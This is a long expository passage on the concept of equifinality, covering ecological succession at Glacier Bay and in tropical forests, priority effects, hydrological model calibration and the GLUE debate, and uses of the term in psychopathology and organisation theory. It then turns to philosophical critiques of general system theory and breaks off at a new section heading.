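Much of the evidence for convergence came from chronosequences, in which ecologists compare sites of different ages and treat them as stages of one process. They assume that today's young sites will follow the path the old ones took. Researchers could check this assumption at Glacier Bay in Alaska, where retreating ice has exposed new ground for more than two centuries.

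Fastie (1995), in *Causes and Ecosystem Consequences of Multiple Pathways of Primary Succession*, used the rings of 850 trees to reconstruct the history of ten sites and found three paths of succession. On ground free of ice before 1840, Sitka spruce established early and western hemlock grew with it. Sitka alder, a shrub that adds nitrogen to the soil, became important and long-lived only on ground exposed since 1840. Black cottonwood dominated the canopy only on ground exposed since 1900. Differences in the soil's parent material could not account for the three paths, but the distance to the nearest source of spruce seed when the ice left explained up to 58 per cent of the variation between sites in how much spruce established early.

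These findings refute the idea of a single route, but equifinality allows any number of routes, and the findings leave open whether the younger forests will end up like the older ones. Soil nitrogen gives some reason to doubt that they will. Fastie (1994), in *Two centuries of primary succession at Glacier Bay, Alaska*, reported that ground exposed since 1840 had gained 2.3 to 3.6 grams of nitrogen per square metre each year, and that some of this ground now held more nitrogen than older sites where alder had never been important. The chronosequence had suggested that soil nitrogen falls late in succession, which would have narrowed the gap, but it had not fallen at sites measured in both 1952 and 1989.

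Direct observation began in 1916, when the ecologist William S. Cooper marked out one-square-metre plots near the ice. *A foundation of ecology rediscovered* (Buma, Bisbing and colleagues, 2017) reported that the plots closer to seed sources had held more species throughout the century. In *100 yr of primary succession highlights stochasticity and competition* (2019), the same group used the plot records to test predictions from chronosequences. According to CU Denver's *Ecologist revives world’s longest running succession study*, a random assortment of first arrivals competed for a few decades and then settled into a community that hardly changed for the next 50 years.

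Fifty years is short compared with the several centuries a Sitka spruce can live. Joseph Connell and Wayne Sousa proposed in 1983 that ecologists call a community stable only after all its individuals have died and been replaced at least once. By that standard, the plots have not shown a climax of any kind.

### Regrowing tropical forests

In 2015, Natalia Norden and colleagues tested how predictable succession is, using repeated surveys of regrowing forest at seven sites in the American tropics. In each plot they tracked the number of stems, the combined cross-section of the trunks and the number of species. Plots at the same site developed very differently, even after the researchers allowed for earlier land use, environment and starting values. Differences between individual plots explained far more of the variation than the age of the forest did. For some of these measures, the best models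 matched the records only when chance had about as much influence as the predictable part of the model.

Stem counts and trunk areas ignore which species are present, so even a coarse description does not guarantee a predictable course. But the study, like Fastie's, mainly concerns the paths of succession, and the plots could still converge later.

In 2021 Lourens Poorter and colleagues estimated how long regrowing forests at 77 tropical sites take to come within 10 per cent of old-growth values. Soil took less than 10 years, and the plants' functional characteristics less than 25. Forest structure and species diversity took between 25 and 60 years, while biomass and species composition took more than 120. A 60-year-old forest can therefore count as recovered in structure but not in species composition. The estimates rest largely on chronosequences, so they share the weakness that Fastie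 found at Glacier Bay.

### When the first arrival wins

Gleason's pools might differ only because some seeds have not arrived yet. Alternatively, the plants that came first might keep later ones out, which ecologists call a priority effect. A standard model of competition separates these possibilities. Let *x* and *y* be the amounts of two plant species, each measured as a fraction of what that species would reach alone, and let *c* be the strength with which each suppresses the other. Then

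dx/dt = x(1 − x − cy)

dy/dt = y(1 − y − cx).

| Starting amounts of the two species | Final amounts with c = 0.5 | Final amounts with c = 1.5 | Final total with c = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| 0.01 and 0.02 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.67 and 0.67 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

When one species already fills the site, a few seedlings of the other grow at a rate of 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.5 this rate is positive, so the second species establishes itself, and both settle at the same level from any starting mix that includes them. With *c* = 1.5 the rate is negative, so later seeds fail however often they arrive, and the first species keeps the site.

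With *c* = 1.5, the model is equifinal only in the total amount of vegetation, which ends at 1 whichever species wins, except after an exact tie. An ecologist who only weighed the plants would find convergence and miss that there were two different communities.

Tadashi Fukami and colleagues found much the same contrast in a Dutch field experiment published in 2005. They started plots on abandoned farmland with different mixtures of plants and then let other species colonise them. After nine years the plots still differed in their species, depending on the initial mixture, but the traits of those species had converged strongly.

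Jonathan Chase's artificial ponds, described in 2007, resemble Gleason's imagined pools. Ponds with similar environments held quite different communities as long as they stayed full. Ponds that had been through a drought were much more alike, probably because only some species could survive it. Harsh conditions leave fewer possible outcomes, so convergence under them is weak evidence for convergence in general.

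### Two lasting states under the same conditions

Priority effects matter most when a community can settle in more than one lasting state, as some chemical reactors can. Shallow lakes are the best-known example. In clear water, rooted plants hold the mud in place and shelter the small animals that eat algae, which keeps the water clear. In murky water, the plants get too little light to grow, so nothing holds the mud and the water stays murky. Over a range of nutrient levels, a lake can remain in either state, and removing many of its fish can sometimes turn it from murky to clear.

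Tropical savanna and forest may be alternatives of the same kind. Carla Staver and colleagues reported in 2011 that where yearly rainfall is between 1,000 and 2,500 millimetres and the dry season is fairly short, tree cover tends to be either high or low, with little in between. Fire maintains this split because grass burns easily and its fires kill young trees, while a closed forest shades out the grass and seldom burns.

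A follower of Clements could answer that savanna is forest held back by fire. This would be reasonable if fire were an outside condition, such as a farmer's yearly burning. But if the grass sustains the fires, they are part of the system, and the same climate has two lasting outcomes, forest and savanna. A satellite map of tree cover cannot establish this, because unmeasured differences in soil or human use could also produce separate groups of forest and savanna sites.

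Experiments are more decisive, but few meet the standard. In 2005 Arne Schröder, Lennart Persson and André de Roos reviewed 35 experiments on alternative stable states. They judged that 13 demonstrated such states, 8 showed their absence and 14 were unsuitable as tests. Most of the positive results came from laboratory experiments on small organisms with short generations, so it remains uncertain how often alternative states occur in nature.

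### Bacteria on a single nutrient

One of those laboratory settings has also produced some of the best evidence for convergence. In 2018 Joshua Goldford and colleagues took twelve samples of bacteria from soil and plants and grew them with glucose as their only carbon source. Every two days they moved a small part of each culture into fresh medium. After twelve transfers, or about 84 generations, every sample had become a community of several species, dominated by the same two families, Enterobacteriaceae and Pseudomonadaceae, in similar proportions.

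The bacterial cultures converged on these families, but the species within them differed from sample to sample and, in most cases, even between cultures that the researchers had started from the same sample.

Metabolism may explain the result. Enterobacteriaceae typically grow fast on glucose and release by-products such as acetate, on which Pseudomonadaceae grow well. Glucose therefore supports two metabolic roles, and several species in each family can fill that family's role. Communities given citrate or the amino acid leucine instead ended with different proportions of families.

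The conditions in the cultures favoured convergence more than most natural ones do. The food supply never varied, and the cultures ran for 84 generations. For a tree that first sets seed at 30, that would take about 2,500 years, during which the climate might well change. But no new species could enter the cultures after the start, which made differences between samples more likely to last.

### How coarse a description can be

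Both Gleason and Tansley saw that the result could depend on how ecologists described the community. Gleason suggested in a footnote that much of the variation within a plant association would disappear if ecologists counted species with the same form and behaviour as a single unit. The Dutch plots and the bacterial cultures support him. Counting roles instead of species is legitimate, but it changes the claim being tested. Clements expected particular dominant plants in each climate, so a community with the same roles but different species would not have met his expectation.

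Tansley pointed out that if the climax means all lasting vegetation within a climatic region, however much it varies, then every region has one climax by definition and the theory is empty. Whittaker's local version has the same problem if an ecologist takes every difference between two mature communities as proof that their sites differ, because then no pair of communities can count against the theory. Experiments avoid this by making the conditions equal from the start.

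A description has to be able to reveal a difference if one exists. "Green plants cover the ground" is too broad to describe a climax for this purpose, because it fits almost any vegetation that lasts. Describing bacterial communities by family meets the requirement, since the original samples differed in their families and a change of nutrient altered the outcome. Total plant cover in the competition model also meets it, because it starts far below its final value and ends at 1.33 instead of 1 when the species compete less strongly.

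The time allowed matters as much as the level of detail. Some argued that vegetation on a hillside is only a passing stage, because erosion will eventually wear the hill away. Tansley replied that hills and vegetation change at very different speeds, and that steep slopes often carry climax vegetation already. If the test allows enough time for a hill to erode, anyone can explain away a plant community that fails to converge by saying it needs more time.

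## How the meaning of equifinality changed in other sciences

Ecologists used equifinality much as Bertalanffy did. Researchers in other fields kept the word but applied it to computer models, mental disorders and the structure of companies. All these uses involve a many-to-one map, a rule that assigns the same output to different inputs, but the inputs and outputs differ from field to field.

| Name | Many inputs | One output | Example |
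|---|---|---|---|
| Equifinality | Initial states | Final state | Tanks that start with 0 and 100 litres both end with 20 |
| Model equifinality | Models or parameter sets | Fit with data | Two models reproduce the same record of river flow |
| Causal equifinality | Causal histories | Disorder | Bereavement and chronic illness both lead to depression |
| Functional equivalence | Designs | Level of performance | A centralised firm and a loose network earn the same profit |

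Bertalanffy's definition is stricter than the other three because it requires every initial state in some range to lead to the same final state. The others require only that some different inputs produce the same output.

### Traces that fit several histories

Geomorphologists, who study landforms, were among the first to borrow the word. Richard Chorley applied Bertalanffy's theory of open systems to landscapes in 1962. But the hydrologist Beven explains in *A manifesto for the equifinality thesis* (2005) that geomorphologists came to use "equifinality" for a difficulty of inference. Similar landforms can result from different processes and histories, so researchers may not be able to infer a landform's cause from the landform alone.

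The tors of Dartmoor in England, piles of bare granite on hilltops, are an example. In 1955 David Linton proposed that groundwater had rotted the surrounding rock deep underground and that erosion later removed the rotted rock. In 1962 John Palmer and R. A. Neilson attributed the tors to frost during cold periods. A tor's shape fits both explanations, so geologists need other evidence, such as how long the rock has been exposed.

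Archaeologists have the same problem with animal bones. If a site has many skulls and feet but few meaty limb bones, hunters may have carried the limbs away, or scavengers and decay may have destroyed them. In 1985 Lee Lyman showed that the bones with the most food value tend to be less dense and therefore less durable, so both processes leave similar collections. Archaeologists can sometimes tell the two processes apart by tooth marks or cut marks. The argument in both fields is that different processes can leave similar evidence, and it doesn't require a system to settle into a steady state.

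### Models that fit the same river

Keith Beven brought the term equifinality into hydrological modelling in 1993. A rainfall-runoff model calculates a river's flow from the rain that falls on the land draining into it. Hydrologists calibrate such a model by adjusting its parameters until the calculated flow matches the recorded flow. Beven argues that many different models and parameter sets usually match the record acceptably, and that forecasts should take all of them into account.

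Suppose a tenth of the water stored in a catchment's soil reaches the river each day. If storage exceeds a threshold, half of the excess also runs off each day. A hydrologist has a record of the flow but cannot observe the threshold, and storage never exceeded 80 millimetres during the record. A model with a threshold of 80 millimetres and one with a threshold of 150 fit the record equally well. Their forecasts differ only when storage exceeds 80 millimetres, as when an exceptional storm raises it to 140.

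| Stored water (mm) | Flow with a threshold of 80 mm (mm a day) | Flow with a threshold of 150 mm (mm a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 |
| 80 | 8 | 8 |
| 140 | 44 | 14 |

Hydrologists use models with this feature. *Beware of complexity bias* (Janssen and Yang, 2026) describes a popular one called HBV. Its 15 parameters include a rate of fast runoff that matters only when storage exceeds a threshold. If calibration sets the threshold above the highest level that storage reached, the record contains no information about that rate.

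In 1992 Beven and Andrew Binley published a method for such cases called generalised likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE). The hydrologist chooses a range for each parameter, draws many parameter sets at random, and runs the model with each. The hydrologist then scores each run by how well it matches the record, discards the sets that score too low, and weights the rest by their scores. The forecasts from the remaining sets give a range instead of a single figure.

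If the hydrologist draws thresholds evenly between 80 and 160 millimetres, all the resulting models fit the record. When storage reaches 140 millimetres, a quarter of the models forecast a flow of 14 millimetres a day, and the other forecasts are spread evenly between 14 and 44. These proportions depend on the chosen range, so with thresholds drawn evenly between 80 and 240 millimetres, five-eighths of the models would forecast 14.

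### The dispute over GLUE

In 2006 Pietro Mantovan and Ezio Todini argued that GLUE is statistically incoherent. Martina and Mantovan (2007) summarise the finding as an inability to extract information efficiently from the observations. The problem lies in the informal scores that many GLUE users choose. A common one is the efficiency,

1 − σₑ²/σₒ²,

where σₑ² is the variance of the model's errors and σₒ² is the variance of the observed flow. If two models have error variances equal to 0.20 and 0.21 of the observed variance, their efficiencies are 0.80 and 0.79. With weights proportional to efficiency, the second model gets 99 per cent as much weight as the first, however long the record is.

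Standard statistics gives a very different answer. If the errors on different days are independent and follow a bell curve, a model's weight is proportional to

(σₑ²)^(−T/2),

where *T* is the number of days. The second model then has about 9 per cent of the first model's weight after 100 days, and less than a ten-billionth of it after 1,000. By this standard, GLUE with an informal score ignores most of what a long record reveals.

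In *Appraisal of the generalized likelihood uncertainty estimation (GLUE) method*, Stedinger, Vogel and colleagues (2008) tested GLUE on a simple linear model for which statisticians know the exact uncertainty. GLUE agreed with the standard analysis when it used a statistically valid weighting, but with informal scores it generally gave the wrong ranges for both the parameters and future observations. They concluded that GLUE's results are arbitrary if the weighting does not reasonably reflect how the model's errors behave.

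Beven replied that hydrologists seldom know how the errors behave. Rain gauges miss storms, models simplify the catchment, and one missed storm can make a model wrong for weeks. If, because errors persist in this way, 1,000 days carry only as much information as 50 independent ones, the second model keeps about 30 per cent of the first model's weight, not a ten-billionth. *So just why would a modeller choose to be incoherent?* (Beven, Smith and Freer, 2008) made small changes to Mantovan and Todini's example so that the assumptions about errors no longer held. The formal method then produced precise but incorrect parameter estimates. The paper also pointed out that GLUE can use a formal weighting when a modeller is willing to make the strong assumptions this requires.

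The critics are right that a GLUE range based on an informal score isn't a probability statement, but Beven is also right that a formal method can greatly understate uncertainty if its assumptions about errors are wrong. The dispute is about how to weight models that fit almost equally well. It doesn't affect the two threshold models, which fit the record identically, so any weighting based on the record alone would be the same for both.

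In his manifesto, Beven also proposed a stricter form of GLUE. Before running any models, the hydrologist decides how far a calculated flow may differ from the recorded one, given the likely errors in the data, and then rejects every model that goes outside these limits. In 1968 the geophysicist Frank Press had used a similar approach to study the interior of the Earth. He tried five million models. Six passed every test, and he rejected three of those as implausible. Sometimes no model passes, and Beven thinks hydrologists learn more from such failures than from models that work. He accepts conventional statistical methods for real-time forecasting, where the aim is to predict the flow rather than represent the catchment realistically.

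### Recent work on model equifinality

Model equifinality also affects the choice between whole models. In *How many models do we need to simulate hydrologic processes*, Knoben, Raman and colleagues (2025) compared a range of models across many river basins. By raw score, almost every model was the best for at least some basins. But once they allowed for the chance effects of a limited record, four models were enough to cover 95 per cent of the basins, and ten covered them all. Most of the leads in raw score may therefore have been due to chance.

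A model can also fit its calibration data closely but predict unseen data much less well. Janssen and Yang calibrated HBV for 401 American catchments. It fitted the calibration data better than a well-known neural network predicted unseen data, but its own performance dropped sharply on unseen data. They suspect that calibration favours parameter values that activate more of the model's parts, because this gives the model more freedom to fit noise. Fitting several features of the flow at once does not necessarily help. In an earlier study they cite, this greatly reduced the number of equally good parameter sets without improving predictions.

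Climate modellers can test for the problem directly by generating artificial observations from parameter values they know. *Optimizing Objective Model Calibration Approaches using Single Column Models* (2026) did this with a model of a single column of the atmosphere, then searched for the parameter values that best reproduced the output. Some sets reproduced it almost exactly but had typical parameter errors of 0.3 to 0.4 on a normalised scale. If the scale runs from 0 to 1 for each parameter, random guesses would have errors about as large.

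Groundwater researchers often use "equifinality" to mean non-identifiability, which occurs when the available data cannot determine a model's parameters. *Bounding the Null Space* (2026) uses the word this way and calculates upper and lower bounds on the quantities that remain uncertain. This usage is clearer than Beven's because it does not suggest that anything in the ground converges.

### Different routes to one disorder

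Developmental psychopathology is the study of how mental disorders arise over a lifetime. Cicchetti and Rogosch (1996), in *Equifinality and multifinality in developmental psychopathology*, took equifinality from Bertalanffy and used it to mean that different people can reach the same outcome by different routes. They paired it with multifinality, which in their use also covers the same adverse event leading to different outcomes in different people. They objected to research that looked only for the main causes of a disorder in a population. A cause that matters a lot in a small group can disappear in an average, so they wanted researchers to follow individuals and plan studies around different routes from the start.

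*Genetic and Environmental Risk Factors Associated With Trajectories of Depression Symptoms* shows both patterns in 3,525 people followed from childhood to young adulthood. A statistical model sorted them into five groups by the typical course of their symptoms. Three of the groups, with 3,224 people in all, started with low levels of symptoms, and 393 of these people (12 per cent) were in the group whose symptoms rose into young adulthood. The other two groups started with raised levels and had 301 people, of whom 98 (33 per cent) were in the group whose symptoms stayed high. A child with raised symptoms was therefore more likely to have high symptoms later, yet 80 per cent of the people in the two groups that ended high had started low.

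These data count against equifinality as Bertalanffy defined it, because people with similar starting levels ended differently. Causal equifinality and multifinality can occur together in one population, whereas equifinality in his sense, over a range of initial states, rules out multifinality over the same range. The five groups show that symptoms took different courses, but showing that the causes differed requires other evidence.

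Research on child maltreatment provides a better test of causes. *Sequelae of child maltreatment*, a 2026 synthesis of 148 meta-analyses, found that every form of maltreatment is related to internalising problems, such as anxiety and depression. All the forms might act through one mechanism, such as a tendency towards negative emotion, or each might have its own. The synthesis argues for a common mechanism because it is the simpler explanation. But it could not measure how many children had suffered several forms at once, and this overlap could also make the effects of each form look alike. The question matters for treatment because a therapy aimed at one mechanism may not help people who became ill through another.

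Different conditions can also look like a single outcome only because they share a name. Zhang, Grove and colleagues report in *Polygenic and developmental profiles of autism differ by age at diagnosis* (2025) that people diagnosed with autism early differ on average from those diagnosed late in both their genetic profile and their development, so their shared diagnosis may not be a shared end state.

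Ajdacic-Gross, Ajdacic and colleagues (2026), in *Complexity and risk factor research in mental disorders*, consider equifinality and multifinality continuing obstacles for psychiatry. Researchers have found dozens of risk factors, but between one third and two thirds of the people with a given disorder report none of them. Many studies also fail to separate what starts a disorder from what keeps it going, which makes it harder to find where routes join or divide. Cicchetti and Rogosch urged researchers in 1996 to plan studies around the two concepts, and Pollak, in *Continuing the momentum of developmental psychopathology*, still lists this among the areas that need more attention.

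### Different designs with equal performance

The psychologists Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn brought equifinality into organisation theory in 1966. They described organisations as open systems and included equifinality among the characteristics that such systems share. They thought that equifinality may decrease as an organisation adopts more mechanisms to regulate its operations. Bertalanffy similarly thought that organisms lose flexibility as they become mechanised.

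Later theorists turned from how an organisation develops to which structure works best. Early contingency theorists, as Furnari (2007) describes them, looked for a fit between pairs of variables, such as a firm's structure and the uncertainty of its environment. This suggests one best structure for each environment. Gresov and Drazin (1997), in *Equifinality: Functional equivalence in organization design*, argued that an organisation must perform certain functions and that different structures may perform them equally well.

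Whether this happens depends on how far the demands on the organisation conflict and how many structures are available to it. If one demand dominates and few structures are available, there may be a single best design. If many are available, several designs may meet that demand equally well, which they called trade-off equifinality. If the demands conflict and many structures are available, organisations may succeed with different combinations of structures (configurational equifinality). If the demands conflict and few structures are available, every organisation falls short on at least one demand (suboptimal equifinality). Payne (2006) studied the performance of firms in this last situation in *Examining Configurations and Firm Performance in a Suboptimal Equifinality Context*.

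Suppose two clinics each have 100 staff hours a week to divide between urgent cases and long-term care. One spends 60 hours on urgent cases and 40 on long-term care, and the other does the reverse. If an hour of each counts equally, both clinics score 100. If an hour of urgent care counts double, the first scores 160 and the second 140. The clinics are equivalent only if performance is measured in a particular way, which is why Gresov and Drazin expected organisations in this position to claim that one function matters more than the others.

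From 2007 Peer Fiss promoted a way to find equivalent designs in data, using qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), a method developed by the sociologist Charles Ragin. Instead of estimating the separate effect of each feature, QCA looks for combinations of features that usually occur with an outcome. It might find, for example, that

high profit = (small AND informal) OR (large AND specialised).

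If 18 of 20 small, informal firms and 17 of 20 large, specialised ones are highly profitable, both designs pass a test that requires 80 per cent of firms to be highly profitable. But "highly profitable" can cover very different profits, so both designs can pass without being equally profitable. The test also does not show that a firm could change from one design to the other and keep its profits.

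Psychologists have since adopted the method. *Configurations of Family Risk Factors and Mental Health Symptoms*, a 2025 study of Chinese schoolchildren, used QCA to identify several combinations of family risks associated with internalising problems. It also cites one combination associated with three kinds of symptoms as evidence of multifinality. But it interprets this combination as a sign that boys tend to have several kinds of symptoms at once, whereas multifinality would require similar children to develop different problems.

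Functional equivalence also occurs inside organisms. Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025), in *Optimization and variability can coexist*, calculated how much visual information 1,141 light receptors would capture if they were arranged in a regular lattice or scattered at random. The lattice captured only slightly more. This may explain how human retinas can work almost as well as possible even though their receptors are arranged rather irregularly, in a pattern that varies from person to person.

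### Facts about systems and limits of inference

Equifinality and functional equivalence describe systems themselves. Tanks that start at different levels end at the same level whether or not anyone measures them, and the receptors lie in different places in different eyes. Model equifinality describes a limit on what can be inferred about a system. Beven writes that the ambiguity "lies not in the system itself" but in choosing between representations of it. Causal equifinality describes the world, since different histories can produce the same disorder, but it also limits inference when a doctor or an archaeologist tries to work out the history from the outcome.

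New data can reduce model equifinality. For example, data from one large storm would distinguish between the two threshold models. But once the water in a tank has settled at 20 litres, no measurement of it can reveal whether the tank started empty or full. Equifinality in a system therefore limits what we can infer about its past, but being unable to infer something about a system does not show that it is equifinal.

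Confusing the two meanings of equifinality can lead to serious mistakes. If two models fit the same river data, a planner might conclude that the difference between them is unimportant, even though one forecasts a flood three times as large as the other. Bertalanffy's distinction between open and closed systems is also irrelevant to model equifinality, which can occur in a closed system. For example, a sealed flask that has settled at 10 units of A and 20 of B could have rate constants of 2 and 1, or of 20 and 10.

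A single study can also mix the senses. *Simulating developmental diversity* compared artificial neural networks that performed a task about equally well, although some had formed poorer internal representations of the task's structure. This is functional equivalence, but the study calls it equifinality, which it explains as several factors leading to one developmental disorder.

Equifinality in Bertalanffy's sense can hide the fact that different models fit the data equally well. In *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models*, Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues (2026) trained ten copies of a model of the global water and carbon cycles, each from a different random start. The data included the total water vapour that rises from the land, but not the share that passes through plants. The copies still arrived at almost the same share,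 within a range of 0.031. This agreement came from the training procedure, which led different starts to nearly the same end, and not from the data. When the researchers changed the training to push the copies apart while protecting their fit to the data, the shares spanned a range of 0.491, yet no copy did worse on the test data than the worst of the original ten.

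## Charges that general system theory was empty, untestable or ideological

Researchers in other fields could borrow equifinality partly because Bertalanffy had presented it as a principle for systems of any kind. Some philosophers thought this generality was the weakness of his whole theory. From 1951 they argued that the theory was empty or untestable, and in the 1970s sociologists added that it served as an ideology for planners. These charges need separate answers, because a theory can be true and still serve as an ideology.

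### Emptiness

In a 1951 symposium on general system theory, the philosopher Carl Hempel argued that noticing that two laws have the same form adds nothing to our understanding of the things they govern. For example, yeast in fresh broth and money at compound interest both grow exponentially, but a biologist learns nothing about yeast by studying compound interest. Only experiments on yeast can establish that the law holds for it.

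In 1956 Roger Buck criticised the version of general system theory that James Grier Miller's group was developing for the study of behaviour. Buck could think of nothing that would not count as a system, and he held that a concept that applies to everything is empty. He also doubted that shared structure matters. The squares on a chessboard alternate between black and white, and the guests at a dinner party may alternate between men and women, but nothing follows from the resemblance.

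Buck's first argument overlooks that a law can apply to everything and still rule something out. The conservation of energy applies to every physical process, yet it rules out perpetual motion machines. General laws of systems would be worth having if they ruled something out too. Bertalanffy's general equations make each element's rate of change depend on the amounts of all the elements. With one element, this excludes oscillation, because the equation allows only one rate of change at each level, and a quantity that rose and fell again would pass the same level in both directions. With two elements, regular cycles become possible, and with three or more, the system can also move irregularly forever. Since a theorist can always add another element, the equations exclude very little until someone specifies them further.

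In *On Systems Analysis* (1976), David Berlinski extended the attack to the mathematics of systems analysis in general. The statistician Cosma Shalizi writes in his online notes *General Systems Theory* (updated 2025) that he used to recommend the book but has become uneasy about it. He still thinks some of Berlinski's criticisms are fully deserved, but finds others unfair or based on misunderstanding.

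Von Bertalanffy fairly stated the objection that his theory was trivial. Two and two make four whether one counts apples, atoms or galaxies, and it might be equally unremarkable that the exponential law appears in different fields. He replied that such laws were only simple illustrations, and that the theory's real subject was the interaction of a large but limited number of elements, which needed new mathematics. In 1972 he repeated that the work was "not a hunt for superficial analogies" and that some of its problems were still unsolved. This describes a worthwhile research programme, but the unsolved problems had not yet yielded laws. The later theorems about chemical reaction networks, obtained by restricting the equations, are a better answer to the charge.

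Bertalanffy's reply about analogies is weaker. He compared the laws of systems with the law of gravitation, which applies to a falling apple, the planets and the tides although they have little else in common. But the same force acts in all three cases, so a measurement in one predicts the others. An apple near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second squared. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre, so its acceleration should be 3,600 times smaller, or 0.0027, and its orbit confirms this. The growth of a fish and the draining of a bath obey equations of the same form, but nobody can predict one from the other. His comparison with probability theory suits his case better, because the same mathematics is useful for both dice and genes even though they share no force.

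Robert Rosen defended this kind of usefulness in a 1979 lecture in Bertalanffy's memory. According to Solving for Pattern's *Robert Rosen* (2013), he thought the essential characteristic of systems theory was that one can learn about a system S by studying another system, S′, even one made of completely different things, provided that the two behave in the same way. An electrical circuit, for example, can stand in for a tank of water. Hempel's point still applies, because one must first study S itself to find out that the two behave alike. Once that is known, an engineer can solve or measure in the circuit what would be difficult to work out in the tank.

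Some definitions of a system do exclude something. Nicholson (2026), in *The Organism as a System*, observes that biologists still do not agree on what a system is, and that most systems biologists use the word for any network they can study with large datasets and computers. He recommends the view of Paul Weiss, an experimental biologist who met Bertalanffy in Vienna in the 1920s. For Weiss, a system differs from an aggregate because changing one of its parts affects others. Bertalanffy's definition also required interaction, but Weiss later added a test that experimenters can apply: the variance of the whole should be much less than the sum of the variances of its parts.

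If two seedlings grow in separate pots and their weights vary independently, each with a variance of 4, their combined weight has a variance of 8. In a shared pot, one seedling may grow at the other's expense, so the combined variance might be only 2, and the shared pot would pass the test. Two seedlings that only share the same weather do well or badly together, so their combined variance is above 8 and they fail. The test answers Buck, though it covers only one kind of organised whole. Nicholson also notes that many biologists find general systems theory and related approaches too abstract to use in the laboratory. Weiss, for whom the system concept was a "silent intellectual guide", remembered Bertalanffy as "more given to extrapolations and broad generalizations".

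### Untestability

The philosopher D. C. Phillips argued in *Holistic Thought in Social Science* (1976) that systems theorists could make predictions only by using the analytic method they rejected. Bailis's *Against and for Holism* sets out the argument. If a whole, E, has three parts, A, B and C, and a part's relations help to make it what it is, then studying A alone is no use. Nor is studying A and B together, because C affects them both. One would have to study all three together, which means that one can understand E only by understanding E. And since E belongs to larger wholes, one would have to know everything before one could know anything. A theorist who avoids this problem by separating E from its surroundings and examining its parts is using the ordinary analytic method.

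Phillips's dilemma is a serious difficulty for anyone who thinks that all of a thing's relations are essential to it, but Bertalanffy did not think so. In 1972 he wrote that one cannot explain the properties of a whole by adding up its parts as they behave in isolation, but that one can derive them from the parts together with the relations between them. His own model of metabolism works this way. The dilemma therefore does not apply to him, but his method then differs from ordinary science much less than he liked to suggest.

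Bailis replies to Phillips that the properties a thing has in isolation show little about those it gets from its relations. The traits we recognise a man by, for instance, do not show whether he is at home or a foreigner abroad. Phillips himself granted that holists were right to stress the relations between parts and to ask for concepts that describe wholes. The remaining dispute is mostly about how much credit holism deserves for these points.

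A simpler form of the charge uses Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific theory must be open to refutation by some possible observation. Suppose a hospital infuses a drug at 40 milligrams an hour and the patient eliminates a fifth of the amount in the body each hour. The amount should settle at 200 milligrams, whether or not the doctor gave a large first dose. Such a prediction fails for the epilepsy drug phenytoin at high enough infusion rates, because the enzymes that break it down become saturated and the amount in the body keeps climbing. A pharmacologist who sees this writes a different equation for phenytoin. The observation refutes the old equation but not general system theory, because the new equation also describes a system.

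Bertalanffy could answer that a failed model does not refute probability theory either. If a coin lands heads 90 times in 100, the result counts against the hypothesis that the coin is fair, not against probability theory. This answer is sound if general system theory is a branch of mathematics, as he said it would be in its finished form. But then he could not count a successful drug model or growth curve as evidence for the theory, because a failed one would not have counted against it.

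Bertalanffy took the phrase "explanation in principle" from Friedrich Hayek, who thought that a theory could predict the general pattern of events without the details, and that such predictions could be wrong. For example, a forecast that the price of bread will rise after a bad harvest doesn't specify by how much, but a fall in the price would contradict it. Bertalanffy's explanation of embryonic development is harder to contradict. When half a sea-urchin embryo becomes a whole larva, he could call it primary regulation, and when half a comb-jelly embryo fails to do so, he could say that mechanization had set in early. Both results fit his explanation unless one can tell beforehand how far an embryo is mechanized.

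### Equifinality as a test case

How well the charges succeed depends on which version of the theory one has in mind, and equifinality comes in at least three.

| Version | What would contradict it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A linear network with steady inflows has one final state if all its material can reach an outflow | No observation, since it is a theorem, though a network may turn out not to be linear | Proved, but narrow |
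| Open systems are equifinal and isolated ones are not | An open reactor with two final states, or an insulated flask that reaches the same state from different mixtures | False |
| Open systems are equifinal once they reach their true final state | Nothing, if "true" means the state that all starting points share | Unfalsifiable |

Unlike "two and two make four", the first version is not trivial. A pharmacologist who knows only which organs exchange a drug and which remove it can use it to conclude, without measuring any rates, that the first dose will not affect the final amount. The version is also useful when it fails, because a final amount that does depend on the first dose shows that some assumption about the body was wrong. Bertalanffy's reply to the charge of triviality succeeds here, but it defends only a theorem about one class of equations.

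The second version would have been the kind of law of systems Bertalanffy wanted, but it has counterexamples on both sides. It becomes the third version if a defender treats every counterexample as a system that has not finished developing, as some followers of Clements did to protect the idea of a single climax. Bertalanffy was more honest in requiring that a system attain a steady state, but this condition does not save the broad claim, because a reactor with two stable states does attain one of them.

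### Rapoport's more modest defence

Anatol Rapoport avoided much of the criticism by claiming less. In the 1960s he described general system theory as an outlook or a methodology rather than a scientific theory. An outlook cannot be refuted, and nobody expects it to be, but it may or may not lead to good questions. Rapoport and H. G. Landau had used the same formulas for the spread of diseases and of information in a 1953 paper.

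Later work on rumours illustrates how far such a comparison can help. In the standard model of an epidemic, people recover after a certain time, however many others are already immune. About 42 per cent of the population escapes infection if each early case infects 1.5 others, but only about 6 per cent if each infects 3. In 1964 Daryl Daley and David Kendall pointed out that people stop spreading a rumour because they keep meeting others who have already heard it. In their model, about 20 per cent of the population never hears the rumour, however often people meet. The comparison with disease suggested which quantities to study, but it would have given the wrong answer if nobody had checked how rumours die out.

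Hempel's objection doesn't refute Rapoport's defence, since Hempel denied only that a shared form explains anything. But the defence doesn't justify everything Bertalanffy had hoped for. In his notes, Shalizi praises many articles in the early volumes of the society's yearbook, which Rapoport edited, but finds in them "nothing remotely resembling a general theory of systems". He accepts that advocates of the approach did worthwhile work but denies that the general theory was responsible for it. This seems right about integral feedback, for example, which biologists took from control engineering.

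### A language for planners

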